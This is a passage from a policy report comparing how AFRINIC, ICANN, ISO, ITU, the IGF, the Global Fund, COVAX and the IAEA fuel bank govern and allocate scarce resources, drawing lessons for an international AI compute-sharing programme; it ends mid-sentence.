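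AFRINIC also lost its functioning board in 2022. On 12 September 2023, the court appointed Mauritius's Official Receiver to preserve the registry as it was, hold a board election and get a chief executive appointed (ICANN, 2023). AFRINIC lost its appeal in October 2024, and the ruling gave the receiver two months to organise the election (NRO, 2024).

No election followed in that time. A second receiver, Gowtamsingh Dabee, took over in February 2025. According to ITREALMS (2025), the prime minister of Mauritius complained that the receivers had failed to hold an election and that AFRINIC had issued no new addresses since November 2024.

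The election finally took place in June 2025, after ICANN and a Tanzanian association of internet providers had tried to stop it in court. They complained, among other things, that Mauritius's Registrar of Companies had listed Cloud Innovation as a member of AFRINIC under company law, which is a different status from being a customer with addresses. The Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AFRINIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025) argues that this listing in effect gave the company a part in AFRINIC's governing board. The court called the listing erroneous but blamed the Registrar, and it let the election go ahead.

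During voting on 23 June, members complained about powers of attorney, the documents that let one person vote for another, and the head of the nominations committee suspended the election. *July 2025 AFRINIC crisis meeting* (2025), from ISPA, South Africa's association of internet providers, says that the receiver announced two days later that counting had continued, then annulled the result that evening. It also says that Cloud Innovation asked the court in July to wind up AFRINIC.

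In September, Mauritius's Electoral Commissioner supervised a second election under a judge's order. It produced a board, but Cloud Innovation challenged that election too. The new board and the receiver then said they were working together. Sakwa (2025), in *Good News for Africa's Internet as AfriNIC Seeks to End Two-Year Receivership*, reported that a court hearing on an application to end the receivership was set for 26 November 2025.

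A year later, the receiver was still in place, and in 2026 the board needed his consent to appoint Mike Silber as chief executive from January 2027, according to AFRINIC's *Latest News & Announcements* (2026). In May, the court issued an interim order against Cloud Innovation over a false claim that judges had approved the leasing of AFRINIC's addresses, and on the same day it let ICANN join the winding-up case (AFRINIC, 2026). In October, Cloud Innovation's name was back on the company register, and AFRINIC demanded its removal.

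The registry's work of bringing members together has partly recovered. Members met in Nairobi in mid-2026 and in Cape Town in November, where the agenda included six draft policies. But only one valid candidate stood for the open post of policy co-chair.

### What went wrong, and what didn't

AFRINIC's crisis grew out of enforcement against one large holder. Consensus was not the main problem, and no single objector in the policy forum brought the registry down. The crisis spread because the same company employed the staff, held the contracts, owned the bank accounts and organised the policy meetings. When creditors, members or courts took hold of the company, all of these functions were therefore affected. For example, the receiver had to jointly convene the policy meeting of December 2025.

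That supports keeping a forum legally separate from the body that makes awards. A lawsuit over an award could then drain the awarding body's funds without freezing the forum's accounts. PTI's separation from ICANN offers only a little of this protection, because PTI depends on ICANN for its contract and board, so a crisis at ICANN would quickly affect it.

But the other four registries combine much the same functions, and none has ended up in receivership. Insider abuse, a fragile board and the last free supply of a valuable resource all made AFRINIC's position worse. Combining the registry's functions seems to have turned a contract dispute into an institutional crisis, but it probably didn't cause the dispute.

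Another remedy, following Lu's argument, is to give the registry fewer rules to enforce. If holders had been free to use or sell addresses anywhere, AFRINIC would have had no reason to investigate. That would have avoided the dispute but undermined the registry's regional purpose, since addresses would tend to go to the highest bidders. A compute programme could face the same choice if recipients started reselling their credits.

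### New rules for registries

In October 2023, a month after the first receiver's appointment, the registries' executive council asked for the rules for recognising registries to be revised. The 2001 rules list ten criteria for admitting a registry. Domain Brief's *Erstmals soll geregelt werden, wie ein RIR seine Anerkennung verliert* points out that they contain no procedure for removing one. An elected advisory council spent more than two years on new drafts and delivered its third in July 2026. By September, that draft was with the executive council and not yet in force, according to NRO's *Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document, Rationale Report, and Next Steps*.

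Several provisions in the NRO Number Council's *Governance Document for the Recognition, Operation, and Derecognition of Regional Internet Registries* relate directly to AFRINIC's troubles. A registry would have to prevent any person or group of affiliated companies from gaining effective control of it. It would have to give members and applicants access to an impartial adjudicator whose decisions they could enforce. It would also have to be audited at least every five years and regularly share its records with an operator that could take over in an emergency.

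If a registry could no longer serve its region, ICANN and two-thirds of the other registries (three of the four) could bring in that operator for 90 days at a time. The previous draft required unanimity, which would have let a single registry block help. Permanently removing a registry would require the same support, and the registry would first have to be given a fair chance to fix its problems.

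The draft also addresses conflicts of interest among the registries. When a new registry applies for recognition, ICANN could disregard a "no" vote from an existing registry that would lose territory or revenue. When a registry faces removal, the others would have to disclose their interests, but only the registry under review would be excluded from the vote. That would leave just four voters, and excluding more could leave too few to decide.

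Amin Dayekh, a network engineer, wants the rules to go further. In CircleID's *The Cavalry Has Finally Arrived* (2026), he proposes a clause on when ICANN and the other registries may ask to appear in lawsuits that threaten a registry. He argues that a court hearing only the immediate parties may see an ordinary company dispute and miss the effects on a whole region. The proposal is sensible, but an agreement among registries can't oblige a Mauritian judge to let them appear. The draft's rules on emergency operators have the same limit, because a receiver answers to the court.

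### How ICANN gives away its auction money

Internet addresses are durable, and registries allocate them by fairly mechanical rules. Distributing compute is more like ICANN's grant programme, where the money gets used up and somebody has to compare the projects.

The money came from auctions of new domain endings. ICANN invited applications for new endings in 2012, and it auctioned an ending when several companies wanted it and couldn't reach an agreement among themselves. The auctions raised more than $200 million, including $135 million for .web alone. A working group from across ICANN's communities considered how to spend the proceeds. It compared a new department inside ICANN, a department that would share the work with an existing nonprofit, and a separate ICANN foundation.

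In its final report in 2020, the group favoured the first two options, and in 2022 the board chose the in-house department. A foundation would have been more independent of ICANN, but it would also have needed its own board, staff and accounts to spend a sum that will eventually run out. ICANN instead limited its board's role in awarding the grants. An independent panel assesses the applications, and the board considers the resulting list as a whole, checking whether the panel followed the rules but not choosing between projects. The first round, in 2024, offered up to $10 million in grants of $50,000 to $500,000.

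The working group also recommended that rejected applicants should not be able to use ICANN's appeal mechanisms against the panel's decisions. ICANN had seen how slow appeals could be when a losing bidder challenged the .web auction. The .web domain ending went live only after 14 years, by Domain Brief's count. The board first tried to limit appeals through a waiver in the application terms, although the working group had called for a change to ICANN's bylaws. ICANN's Intellectual Property Constituency formally objected that the board was departing from a recommendation it had already accepted.

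A compute programme could easily copy the panel and the board that checks only procedure. The limit on appeals is harder to defend. It saves time and money, but an applicant who thinks a panel member was biased has to rely on the organisation that appointed the panel. Allowing appeals only for bias and procedural errors, with a short deadline, would add relatively little time and expense.

### What carries over to compute

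The most useful lesson from the registries is that even a large, quarrelsome community can agree on a rule like the 1,024-address cap. A compute group could set a similar rule for small awards, such as giving any university laboratory in a member country 500 GPU-hours a year after a basic check. At that size, the pool of 1,000,000 hours would serve 2,000 laboratories.

Large awards of compute don't fit the registry model. A registry mostly asks whether a network needs the addresses, which it can check against equipment and customer numbers. Nearly every serious AI laboratory could truthfully say that it needs 200,000 GPU-hours, so a test of need alone would rule out few applicants. Somebody has to judge merit, and ICANN's grants are the better model for that.

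The biggest difference between a registry and a compute programme is cost. A registry supplies little more than entries in a database, so members' fees can pay for it. The draft rules forbid a registry from depending financially on governments or private parties for its services, apart from neutrally administered fees. A compute programme could hardly meet that standard, because the poorest users would drop out if they had to pay the full cost, and the programme would depend on donors if they paid instead.

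A compute operator would also be harder to replace than a registry operator. Another registry can take over from a copy of the records, which is why a 90-day emergency arrangement is realistic, but a new compute operator would need machines as well as a copy of the award list. If the operator of 1,000 chips stopped work for 90 days, the programme would lose 2,160,000 GPU-hours unless it had reserved capacity elsewhere. A group that rents from several cloud companies would be better protected than one that owns a single cluster.

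Compute should be easier to distribute than addresses in one respect, because addresses last and compute gets used up. Cloud Innovation has had a valuable holding to defend year after year, but a laboratory that receives 40,000 GPU-hours for a month has nothing left to defend once it has used them. If the laboratory breaks the rules halfway through the month, the operator can stop its jobs, whereas AFRINIC had to try to take back addresses that were already in use.

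The same feature makes mistakes hard to correct. A court can restore a block of addresses after two years, but not machine time that has already passed. An appeal that takes 60 days comes too late for a 30-day award unless the programme reserves hours for successful appellants. A network may need new addresses only when it grows, but because compute hours run out, a laboratory may apply for more every few months, and each round gives disappointed members another reason to raise the matter in the forum.

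## How do standards bodies and policy forums keep services apart from deliberation?

A forum can keep disappointed applicants from bringing it their grievances by letting someone else handle their applications. ICANN set up its operator, PTI, as a separate company partly so that it could hold PTI to a contract. ISO leaves most services to outside organisations. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, keeps them in-house but gives its staff little discretion. The Internet Governance Forum provides no services.

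### Why ISO doesn't certify

ISO writes standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality management, but leaves certification to outside bodies. These bodies inspect companies, decide whether they meet the standard, and issue the certificates that many companies advertise. ISO doesn't let anyone use its logo to advertise a certificate. A national accreditation body may check that a certifier is competent. ISO doesn't accredit certifiers either, according to its *How to verify an accredited certification*, but one of its committees writes the standards that certifiers are supposed to follow.

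ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines certification as written assurance from an independent body. ISO does not certify companies itself, and it would find it hard to be independent about its own standards if it did. If it sold certificates, it would earn more by writing standards that many companies needed to be certified against. It would also be judging companies that help write its rules, and a company that failed its inspection could ask its national delegates to get the standard changed.

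ISO leaves certification to separate bodies and so gives up most of its control over how others apply its standards. It tells people with a complaint about a certificate to take it to the certifier. If that isn't possible, ISO can help the parties talk to each other, but it doesn't guarantee a resolution or accept liability. Accreditation of certifiers is voluntary, so customers may have to find out for themselves whether anyone has checked a certifier. The separation also moves part of the conflict of interest to the certifiers, who have a reason to be lenient because companies choose and pay them.

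Certificates are also easier to hand over to outsiders than compute because they aren't scarce.

### Who keeps ISO's registers

Some standards need a permanent service. The standard for book numbers (ISBNs) describes what a number looks like, but somebody has to make sure that no two publishers get the same one. ISO usually appoints an outside "registration authority" for such jobs. ISO's *Maintenance agencies* lists the International ISBN Agency for books, the bank messaging network SWIFT for international bank account numbers, and the record industry's trade body, IFPI, for codes that identify recordings. ISO's own secretariat maintains the country codes, such as KE for Kenya.

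Each authority is the only one for its standard, which the ISO/IEC rules describe as creating a "de facto monopoly". The rules include checks on this monopoly. The committee that writes the standard must issue a public call for candidates and publish the weight of each selection criterion. Candidates must show they have the money, staff and facilities for the job. The winner signs a contract and may charge fees only with permission and only to cover its costs. It reports to the committee every year on its service and any complaints. If it performs poorly, the committee can audit it or, in severe cases, recommend ending the contract.

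The standard must not name the authority. It links to a web page that does, so ISO can change the authority without revising the standard. A compute group could likewise keep its cloud provider's name out of its eligibility rules.

The committee supervises the authority but must not help provide the service or hear appeals from users. According to the rules, hearing appeals might give the impression that ISO or IEC was responsible for the service. The restriction protects the standards bodies better than it protects users, who have to rely on the authority's own complaints process. That may be acceptable for book numbers, since a publisher can usually get another one, but a laboratory that loses a competition for GPU-hours needs an outside appeal more.

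### How a library gets its code

The register of library codes is one such service that is kept well apart from the committee that wrote the standard. Libraries, archives and museums use these codes, called ISILs, to identify one another in shared catalogues and loan systems. A Danish government agency is the worldwide registration authority, but it leaves nearly all the decisions to others.

A library in Germany applies to the German allocation agency, which gives it a code beginning with DE. The Danish authority registers the agency responsible for each country's codes, so it doesn't need to know whether a particular library qualifies. *Registration Allocation Agencies* requires each national agency to be widely accepted among the institutions it serves. If it is unclear which body should be the agency, the Danish authority asks the country's ISO member, so a dispute between two German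 library associations over the role would be handled in Germany.

The ISAN register assigns numbers to films and other audiovisual works. Its international agency in Geneva directly serves countries that have no ISAN agency of their own.

An international compute programme could likewise give each country a block of GPU-hours and let a national agency choose which laboratories use them. With 20 countries, the international body would make 20 decisions instead of several hundred. But those 20 would be the hardest, because GPU-hours, unlike library codes, are scarce.

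### How a satellite operator claims frequencies

ITU deals with radio frequencies, which can run short because two satellites that use the same ones too close together can interfere with each other. Governments therefore meet every few years at a World Radiocommunication Conference to revise the Radio Regulations, a binding treaty on who may use which frequencies and how. ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau then applies the treaty to individual claims.

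Most commercial satellite projects have to go through a process called coordination. ITU, in *ITU Radio Regulatory Framework for Space Services*, describes its principle as "first come, first served". A claim goes through six main steps:

1. The operator applies to its national regulator, such as Ofcom in the United Kingdom, because ITU accepts claims only from governments.
2. The regulator sends the Bureau a coordination request with the technical details. The operator now has seven years to start using the frequencies.
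3. The Bureau checks the request against the Radio Regulations, identifies the countries whose systems it might affect, and publishes the results. It is supposed to do this within four months.
4. Other countries have four months to comment.
5. The governments concerned negotiate ways to avoid interference.
6. The regulator submits the final details, including who is building and launching the satellite, and confirms that it is in use. The Bureau then enters it in the Master International Frequency Register, and other countries have to take it into account when they plan their own systems.

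A country can delay a newcomer at the fifth step but can't veto it outright. In some forms of coordination, a government that fails to answer within four months counts as unaffected. *Regulatory Process for Satellite Networks/Systems Subject to Coordination* (Karina, 2024) explains that the Bureau can record a system even without every agreement. The newcomer has to show that it tried to coordinate and must eliminate any harmful interference. It can then go ahead, though in a weaker position than if it had full agreement. The rules also require both sides to make every possible effort to solve the problem, so a country can't refuse to talk just because it was first.

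This system protects the Bureau's neutrality because its staff never have to decide whose satellite is more useful. They compare frequencies, dates and signal strengths with published limits, and other governments' engineers can repeat the calculations. But the staff also can't move a flood-warning service ahead of a country's fifth television satellite in the queue.

Allocating compute first come, first served would favour laboratories with staff ready to apply on the first morning. If each asked for 40,000 GPU-hours, the first 18 applications would use up a pool of 720,000, even if a later applicant had a better project.

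### Reserving a place for every country

ITU's members foresaw a similar problem in the geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. Rich countries could fill the best positions before others had a space industry. The members therefore set aside a share of some frequency bands in advance for every country, including those that could not use their share yet.

One of these plans gives each country an orbital position and 800 MHz of bandwidth in each direction for a satellite that covers its own territory. Another, for television, generally gives countries in Europe and Africa 10 channels each and countries in most of Asia and the Pacific 12. A country that joins ITU later can ask for its own allotment under the first plan, and the Bureau handles that request before any others it hasn't yet examined.

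A country also can't easily lose its allotment. If it files to use the allotment but has no satellite operating within eight years, the Bureau cancels the filing and restores the allotment for the country's national territory.

Like the equal shares in Scharpf's West German programmes, the plans avoid a lot of negotiation but take little account of need. A small island state has the same 800 MHz as India. The plans let countries add other systems in the reserved frequencies if these don't cause unacceptable interference to the allotments, so not all of the reserved spectrum has to go unused.

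Reserving compute would be more wasteful, because idle GPU-hours, unlike empty orbital positions, can't be used later. Suppose a programme reserved half of its 720,000 GPU-hours for 20 countries. Each would get 18,000, enough to run 25 chips for a month. To avoid waste, the operator would have to lend a country's idle chips to other users and take them back when the country needed them. That works for jobs that can pause and resume, but the borrowers couldn't be sure when their jobs would finish.

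### Paper satellites

A queue also rewards people for joining it before they have a real project. Engineers call the result "paper satellites", which exist only as claims in ITU's files. Later applicants still have to coordinate with them. Thailand's telecoms regulator described the loophole in a preparatory paper for the 2015 radio conference (NBTC, 2015). Governments did not have to withdraw a claim before its seven years were up, even if they no longer meant to use it. Some also sent further advance notices every 18 months, which left later applicants unsure what they had to plan around.

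ITU's members have tried several remedies. In 1997, they began requiring evidence of a real project, including the name of the manufacturer, the date of the contract and the number of satellites ordered. ITU started charging for filings it received after 7 November 1998. In 2012, a conference decided that a geostationary satellite had to stay in position for 90 days in a row to count as in use.

Large constellations in lower orbits then created a new loophole, because a government could secure frequencies for a whole fleet by launching one satellite. In a report that ITU later quoted, the Bureau's director warned the 2015 conference that speculative claims could lead to "spectrum warehousing". Members responded by setting deadlines. According to *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (Forrester, 2026), an operator must deploy 10% of its satellites within nine years of filing, 50% within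 12 and all within 14. ITU publishes a table of the deadlines for each constellation, so competitors can see which operators are late.

Satellite operators now ask the ITU for more time. SatNews' *ITU Rejects Globalstar Extension Request for French-Licensed HIBLEO Fleet* (2026) reported one refusal in July 2026. Open Cosmos asked for an extra year in October, according to SatNews' *Open Cosmos Seeks One-Year ITU Regulatory Extension After Missing Constellation Deployment Milestones* (2026).

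The deadlines still allow large claims. By June 2026, China had filed for about 244,000 communications satellites and had between 1,300 and 1,900 in orbit. TechNews' *申報 24.4 萬顆衛星、在軌僅千餘顆，中國遭批頻譜囤積* (2026) reports accusations that China is hoarding spectrum. Forrester thinks the plans look real enough. Both views fit the evidence, because the first 10%, or 24,400 satellites, isn't due until nine years after filing. In the meantime, anyone who wants the same frequencies has to coordinate with China.

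Hoarding is easier to catch with compute because the operator can meter use by the hour. A laboratory with 40,000 GPU-hours for a month might have to use 4,000 in the first week or give up the rest. But some laboratories would then run pointless jobs to meet the deadline, so the operator would need to let them return hours without a penalty.

### Who pays for the queue

The Bureau's engineers may be impartial, but governments set their budget and the fees that satellite operators pay. ITU's *Cost Recovery for the Processing of Satellite Network Filings* (2026) reports that processing cost 23.2 million Swiss francs in 2025, while ITU invoiced only 8.0 million. ITU's *Satellite Network Filings* (2026) uses a different method and puts the cost at 15.8 million, still about twice the amount invoiced. Fees have fallen short of costs since 2021, and ITU's regular budget has covered the difference.

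A hiring freeze has left several of the Bureau's posts empty. Coordination requests took 14 months to process in early 2026, down from 17 in June 2025 but still far longer than the required four. Those 14 months use up a sixth of the operator's seven years.

Members also disagree about who should pay. Every country gets one free filing of its choice a year. Countries with many satellites often use it on their most complex and expensive filing. Some developing countries use theirs in deals with large satellite companies from rich countries. The ITU secretariat has suggested making only each country's cheapest filing free or limiting free filings to poorer countries.

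In 2025, the United States proposed higher unit fees for satellite constellations but wanted a cap to stop fees from reaching hundreds of thousands of francs, according to a document on the ITU website. In April 2026, Russia, Armenia and Belarus proposed leaving ITU's indirect costs out of the fees, according to ITU's *Improvement of cost recovery mechanism for satellite network filings* (2026). An interim fee increase took effect on 1 January 2026. In December 2025, governments submitted more than twice as many filings in the unplanned bands as in an average month of that year, probably to avoid the higher fees.

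ITU has kept politics out of case decisions much better than out of funding. Members that file many claims help set the fees for claims. Those fees are also too low to discourage much speculation, since an average coordination request costs about 20,000 francs and a constellation can cost billions. A compute programme with an impartial operator could have the same problem if its users' governments controlled the operator's budget.

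### A forum without power

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) avoids these problems because it has no resources to distribute. It came out of a dispute over who should oversee the internet at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which ended in Tunis in 2005. A UN working group, WGIG, had proposed a forum with a very light structure and treated oversight as a separate question. Governments agreed on the forum even though they couldn't agree on oversight.

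Paragraph 77 of the Tunis Agenda, in ITU's *World Summit on the Information Society*, gives the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) no oversight function and bars it from replacing existing institutions. The forum must be neutral, avoid duplicating others' work and produce nothing binding. It also has "no involvement" in the day-to-day or technical running of the internet. Under paragraph 72, it may discuss policy, share good practice, raise new issues and, where appropriate, make recommendations.

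According to a CircleID commentary at the time, everyone could find what they wanted in the deal, because ICANN had survived and governments could believe they would have an equal role.

Critics have long dismissed the IGF as a talking shop, and its mandate supports that description. For example, the Tunis Agenda gives the IGF a mandate to advise on making the internet more available and affordable in developing countries but no money to connect anyone, so governments that want cables or cheaper access have to seek help elsewhere.

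The IGF's defenders reply that people attend because the forum makes no decisions. *IGF Delegation Readings* (2021) argues that participants can raise an issue there without worrying about a decision against their interests, and that the discussion can still shape decisions elsewhere. BTW Media's *Why the IGF was useful because it was powerless* adds that companies could explain their operations without accepting a global licensing authority. A paper on the IGF website says the forum is open to everyone on equal terms.

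The defence is plausible, but ITU is a partial counterexample. Governments keep attending its conferences even though the results are binding, because staying away would let others write the rules. Companies and civil society groups have less reason to attend, since only governments can vote. A forum's lack of power therefore probably matters most when it wants governments, companies and civil society groups to take part as equals, as many AI forums do.

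Until recently, the IGF also lacked a permanent mandate. Under the Tunis Agenda, the UN Secretary-General had to consider within five years whether it should continue, and the UN later renewed it for limited periods. Digital Watch's *WSIS+20 Process* describes how the UN's 20-year review of the summit drew on work at several other meetings, including the forum's own. The General Assembly finished the review in December 2025 and made the IGF permanent, but didn't give it power to make binding decisions or run services.

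A permanent forum can more easily stay out of service delivery. A group that has to justify itself every few years needs visible results, and a pool of GPU-hours is easier to show than a better-informed debate. Newer forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance may be under more of that pressure than the IGF now is.

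## What do international funds and reserves show about many-party boards that hand out resources?

Unlike the IGF, some international bodies bring governments, companies and civil society together to distribute resources. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has distributed health grants this way since 2002, and COVAX did the same with vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a reserve of reactor fuel under a board of governments.

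### From request to grant at the Global Fund

The Global Fund has no offices in the countries it supports. Instead, each country forms a "country coordinating mechanism", a committee of officials, charities, companies, foreign donors and people living with the diseases the fund fights. In 2016, there were 119 national committees and 25 regional ones. A UN proposal for an AI fund borrows from this model.

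A country that wants money for mosquito nets can apply to the Global Fund through a national committee. Under the Fund's *Country Coordinating Mechanism Policy* (2018), this committee consults widely, writes the funding request and nominates a Principal Recipient, the organisation that will receive the money and run the programme. The Fund's staff then check whether the committee follows the Fund's rules. Under Fund guidance, a separate panel can let a doubtful request proceed on condition that the committee fixes its problems by the time the Fund draws up the grant. The Technical Review Panel, a group of outside experts, assesses the request, and the Fund's Board approves the money.

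The committee then monitors the recipient and can start the process of replacing it if it keeps performing poorly. The Fund's Inspector General can audit the grant and everyone involved. That office is independent but part of the Fund, and it answers to the Board through the audit committee, according to the Global Fund (2025).

A compute programme could copy most of these steps, though the nomination is the weakest one. A national committee could nominate a university computing centre to manage the country's GPU-hours, and outside experts could judge the plan.

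### When committee members also want the grants

The organisations that know most about treating AIDS in a country are often the ones already doing it. They belong on the committee, but they also want the money. The Fund lets them serve as members and relies on them to recuse themselves when they have a conflict of interest. Its guidelines allowed each constituency, such as charities, no more than one conflicted member, so that the constituency still had a vote when that member left the room.

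Many committees didn't follow these rules. The Global Fund's Inspector General audited 50 of them (Global Fund, 2016). In 62%, the conflict-of-interest policy didn't cover every member or didn't make every conflicted member step out. In 48%, the past year's minutes contained no evidence that anyone had applied the procedures. In 46%, a single constituency had more than two conflicted members.

When minutes are missing, a rejected charity can't find out whether anyone steered a grant to their own organisation. The problems also went beyond conflicts of interest, as only nine of the 101 committees the Fund had assessed met all its eligibility requirements and minimum standards.

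Compliance was supposed to be a condition of funding, but the Fund's staff continued to give grants to committees that fell short, often without setting firm deadlines for improvement. The rule may have been weakly enforced because cutting off a country would have hurt patients first. A compute programme could more credibly threaten to cut off recipients, because most laboratories can survive a year without free GPU-hours.

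It is harder to tell how much bad committees damaged the grants. The auditors note that all 20 of the riskiest countries had non-compliant committees, but 91% of all committees were non-compliant, so you would expect about 18 in any group of 20. They also found a strong correlation between committee performance and risk, though a country in turmoil is likely to have both a weak committee and risky grants. They cite a study in which 79% of poorly rated grants improved after their committees got better at oversight. The study came from Grant Management Solutions, a US-funded project that helped committees improve their oversight, so it was evaluating its own work.

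The audit also gives reason to doubt that resources will strengthen a forum. The Fund wanted its committees to coordinate all work on the three diseases, but 82% of respondents to the auditors' survey said that their committee dealt largely with the Fund's own grants. In some countries, such as Botswana and Vietnam, the committees also coordinated other health programmes. Of nine countries that the Fund had stopped supporting, only one still had a committee. Most members seem to have joined for the money, so a forum that offers compute to attract governments could lose them when the compute runs out.

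Running the committees also cost the Fund an average of $6.4 million a year, or about $44,000 per committee. If 20 countries split 1,000,000 GPU-hours equally, each country's share would be worth $150,000, and $44,000 is nearly 30% of that.

### Stricter rules, and another conflict in Benin

The Fund already had a rule against self-dealing, but enforcing it was the bigger problem. The version on the Ghana CCM website tells members to stay out of decisions in which they have an obvious conflict of interest, including the choice of recipients.

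According to a Global Fund board paper, the Board replaced the old guidelines with the current policy in May 2018. Committees must now adopt a code of ethical conduct, apply their conflict-of-interest policy to members' alternates and secretariat staff, and document how they handled conflicts when they nominated a recipient. The Fund checks compliance with the ethics requirement every year and can ask for a member's removal. The Global Fund's *Policy on Conflict of Interest* (2020) also covers committee members.

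Progress has been slow. In 2023, the Global Fund's Inspector General found material delays in a programme to improve the committees. A Global Fund (2024) report on Benin described almost exactly the conflict that the rules were meant to prevent. The committee's chair had voted on the choice of Principal Recipient while also serving as that recipient's president. Until March 2022, Benin's head of state had been both chair of the committee and president of CNLS-TP, a national health council, and few committee secretaries would ask a head of state to recuse himself.

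This shows a risk in letting national agencies choose which laboratories get GPU-hours, an idea borrowed from library codes. Each country could end up with a smaller version of the same dispute. In a country with three serious AI laboratories, nearly everyone qualified to judge the applications will work at one of them or know the people who do, so reviewers from abroad would help.

### How COVAX divided its vaccines

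COVAX began in April 2020 as a joint project of the World Health Organization (WHO), Gavi, which finances vaccines for poorer countries, and CEPI, which funds vaccine development. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, handled much of the buying and shipping. Richer countries could join at their own expense, and donors paid for vaccines for 92 poorer countries through a fund called the Advance Market Commitment.

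COVAX first divided its doses by a formula that gave each country a share proportional to its population, until it had enough for 20% of its people. If 6 million doses were available for two countries with 10 million and 50 million people, the smaller would get 1 million and the larger 5 million.

Gavi's *COVAX* (2020) describes how three bodies shared the work of allocating vaccine doses. A joint taskforce of WHO and Gavi staff checked the data, ran the allocation model and proposed how many doses each country should get. The taskforce could adjust the result for practical reasons if it recorded them. An independent validation group then reviewed the proposal and could ask for a new run. Once the group was satisfied, Gavi's COVAX office carried out the allocation.

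The validation group had 12 members, who served in a personal capacity, according to WHO's *What Needs to Change to Enhance Covid-19 Vaccine Access* (2021). Under Gavi's plan, though, the lead agencies would jointly nominate them, so the members would owe their seats to the organisations whose work they checked.

COVAX's conflict-of-interest rules required members of its coordinating body and committees to leave any discussion in which they had a financial or personal stake. If the stake belonged to a member's employer, the chair decided case by case. That gave the chair a lot of discretion, because the coordinating body included people from two vaccine manufacturers, GSK and Biological E.

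By early 2022, vaccines were plentiful, and COVAX began asking countries what they wanted. By the sixteenth round, every participant received as many doses as it had requested, but only 63% of the 57.5 million doses were of the product requested. From August, countries could order at any time, and Gavi's chief executive had the final say. The validation group moved from checking allocations to giving advice, according to WHO's *Independent Allocation of Vaccines Group (IAVG)*. A compute programme could also drop much of its review process when compute is plentiful, if it could bring the process back quickly.

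COVAX's population formula worked reasonably well. The consultancy Itad (2023), which evaluated COVAX's first two years for Gavi, found the allocation flexible and generally equitable. Population is a sensible guide when everybody needs roughly the same dose, but a poor one for compute. If three countries with 200 million, 50 million and 1 million people divided 1,000,000 GPU-hours by population, they would get about 797,000, 199,000 and 4,000, even if the smallest had the best laboratory and the largest had none ready to use its share.

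### A fair formula and too few doses

For most of 2021, a shortage of doses limited what COVAX could distribute. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) compares COVAX's deliveries with its original targets.

| Recipients | Target for the end of 2021 | Doses delivered |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 2 billion | Almost 1 billion by the end of 2021 |
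| The poorer countries that donors paid for | 950 million | 833 million by the end of 2021 |
| Countries that paid for themselves | 950 million | Just over 200 million by the end of 2023 |
| Refugees and displaced people | 50 million | Nearly 2.5 million by the end of 2023 |

By the time COVAX closed in December 2023, it had delivered almost 2 billion vaccine doses to 146 countries, with 89% going to the poorer participating countries. It supplied 74% of all the doses that low-income countries received, but only about 13% of the world's doses between December 2020 and November 2023. Another passage of the evaluation gives the worldwide share as 8%. According to Gavi (2023), two-dose coverage reached 57% in the poorer participating countries, compared with 67% worldwide.

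Most of the shortfall came from decisions COVAX didn't control. Its own validation group complained in WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022* (2021) that rich nations had "largely sidestepped COVAX" and hoarded doses. COVAX also depended heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India, and India halted exports in 2021. Itad concludes that the designers were too optimistic about how rich governments and manufacturers would behave, and that COVAX lacked the market power to compete with them.

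A compute programme would probably have even less market power than COVAX, which bought vaccines for much of the world. A programme with a few million dollars would be a minor customer of companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and a better committee structure wouldn't change that.

### Donors and overlapping agencies

Donors became more important as COVAX struggled to buy enough vaccines. By the end of 2023, 47% of the doses it had shipped were donations. COVAX kept accepting donations even when it had a surplus, partly to maintain good relations with donors. Meanwhile, it negotiated its own firm orders down from 2.2 billion doses to 1.4 billion. The donations had benefits, including better access to the mRNA vaccines that many countries wanted, but they also show how donors can influence a programme without voting.

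Some donors also had formal power. Several people sat on both Gavi's Board and a group representing the donors. This caused friction when COVAX had to decide what to do with $2.49 billion of leftover money. Some of the people RTI International interviewed thought Gavi's Board should consult the donors but make the decision alone. Others wanted the partner agencies and recipient countries to have more say. A compute fund could avoid much of this argument by deciding at the start who controls unspent money and credits.

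The agencies also hindered one another. UNICEF normally negotiates vaccine purchases, but Gavi took over that job for COVAX. Gavi staff told the evaluators their organisation could act faster and take more risk. UNICEF staff said the arrangement wasted their experience and produced two sets of contracts, both covering shipping. The agencies competed for money from the same donors and criticised one another to those donors. Countries received conflicting messages, and many had lost trust in COVAX by 2022 because it hadn't been able to tell them when their doses would arrive.

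COVAX also placed a heavy burden on the existing governance of its host, Gavi, and left the management team overworked, according to a summary on Gavi's website of the first evaluation. A forum with a small secretariat would have even less capacity for a new distribution programme.

Itad recommends that any successor to COVAX have a single governance body overseeing every participating agency. In a later summary, Itad calls for one coherent structure to cover procurement, allocation, financing and delivery support. This carries a risk seen at AFRINIC, where a legal dispute spread because a single company held every function. But COVAX's worst disputes over responsibilities were between agencies with neighbouring parts of the same service, such as negotiating purchases and arranging shipments. One overseer could settle those disputes without holding every function itself, because an independent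 group could still review allocations.

The agencies commissioned these evaluations themselves, and much of the evidence comes from interviews with insiders. But the insiders criticised one another freely, so the evaluators probably did not hide the worst problems.

### A fuel bank with the rules set in advance

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium. The plants that make it can also make material for weapons, so other governments worry when a country builds one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, proposed an international reserve of this fuel so that countries worried about their supply wouldn't feel the need to build their own plants. According to NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank*, the proposal reached the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors in December 2010, four years after NTI first made it.

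The Board authorised the bank that month, and Kazakhstan offered to host it the following July, according to Frontline's *Nuclear Energy*. The Board then had to approve an agreement with Kazakhstan and another with Russia for transporting the fuel, which it did in June 2015, according to the Arms Control Association's *Kazakhstan Approved as Fuel Bank Site* (2015). The bank opened in December 2019, nine years after the Board authorised it.

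Setting up the bank and running it for its first ten years cost $150 million, according to NS Energy. The money came from voluntary contributions by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the United States, the European Union and several other governments. The bank holds 90 tonnes of uranium, enough to power a large city for three years, according to an IAEA estimate quoted in The Astana Times.

A country can draw on the reserve only if it meets five criteria, which the IAEA publishes:

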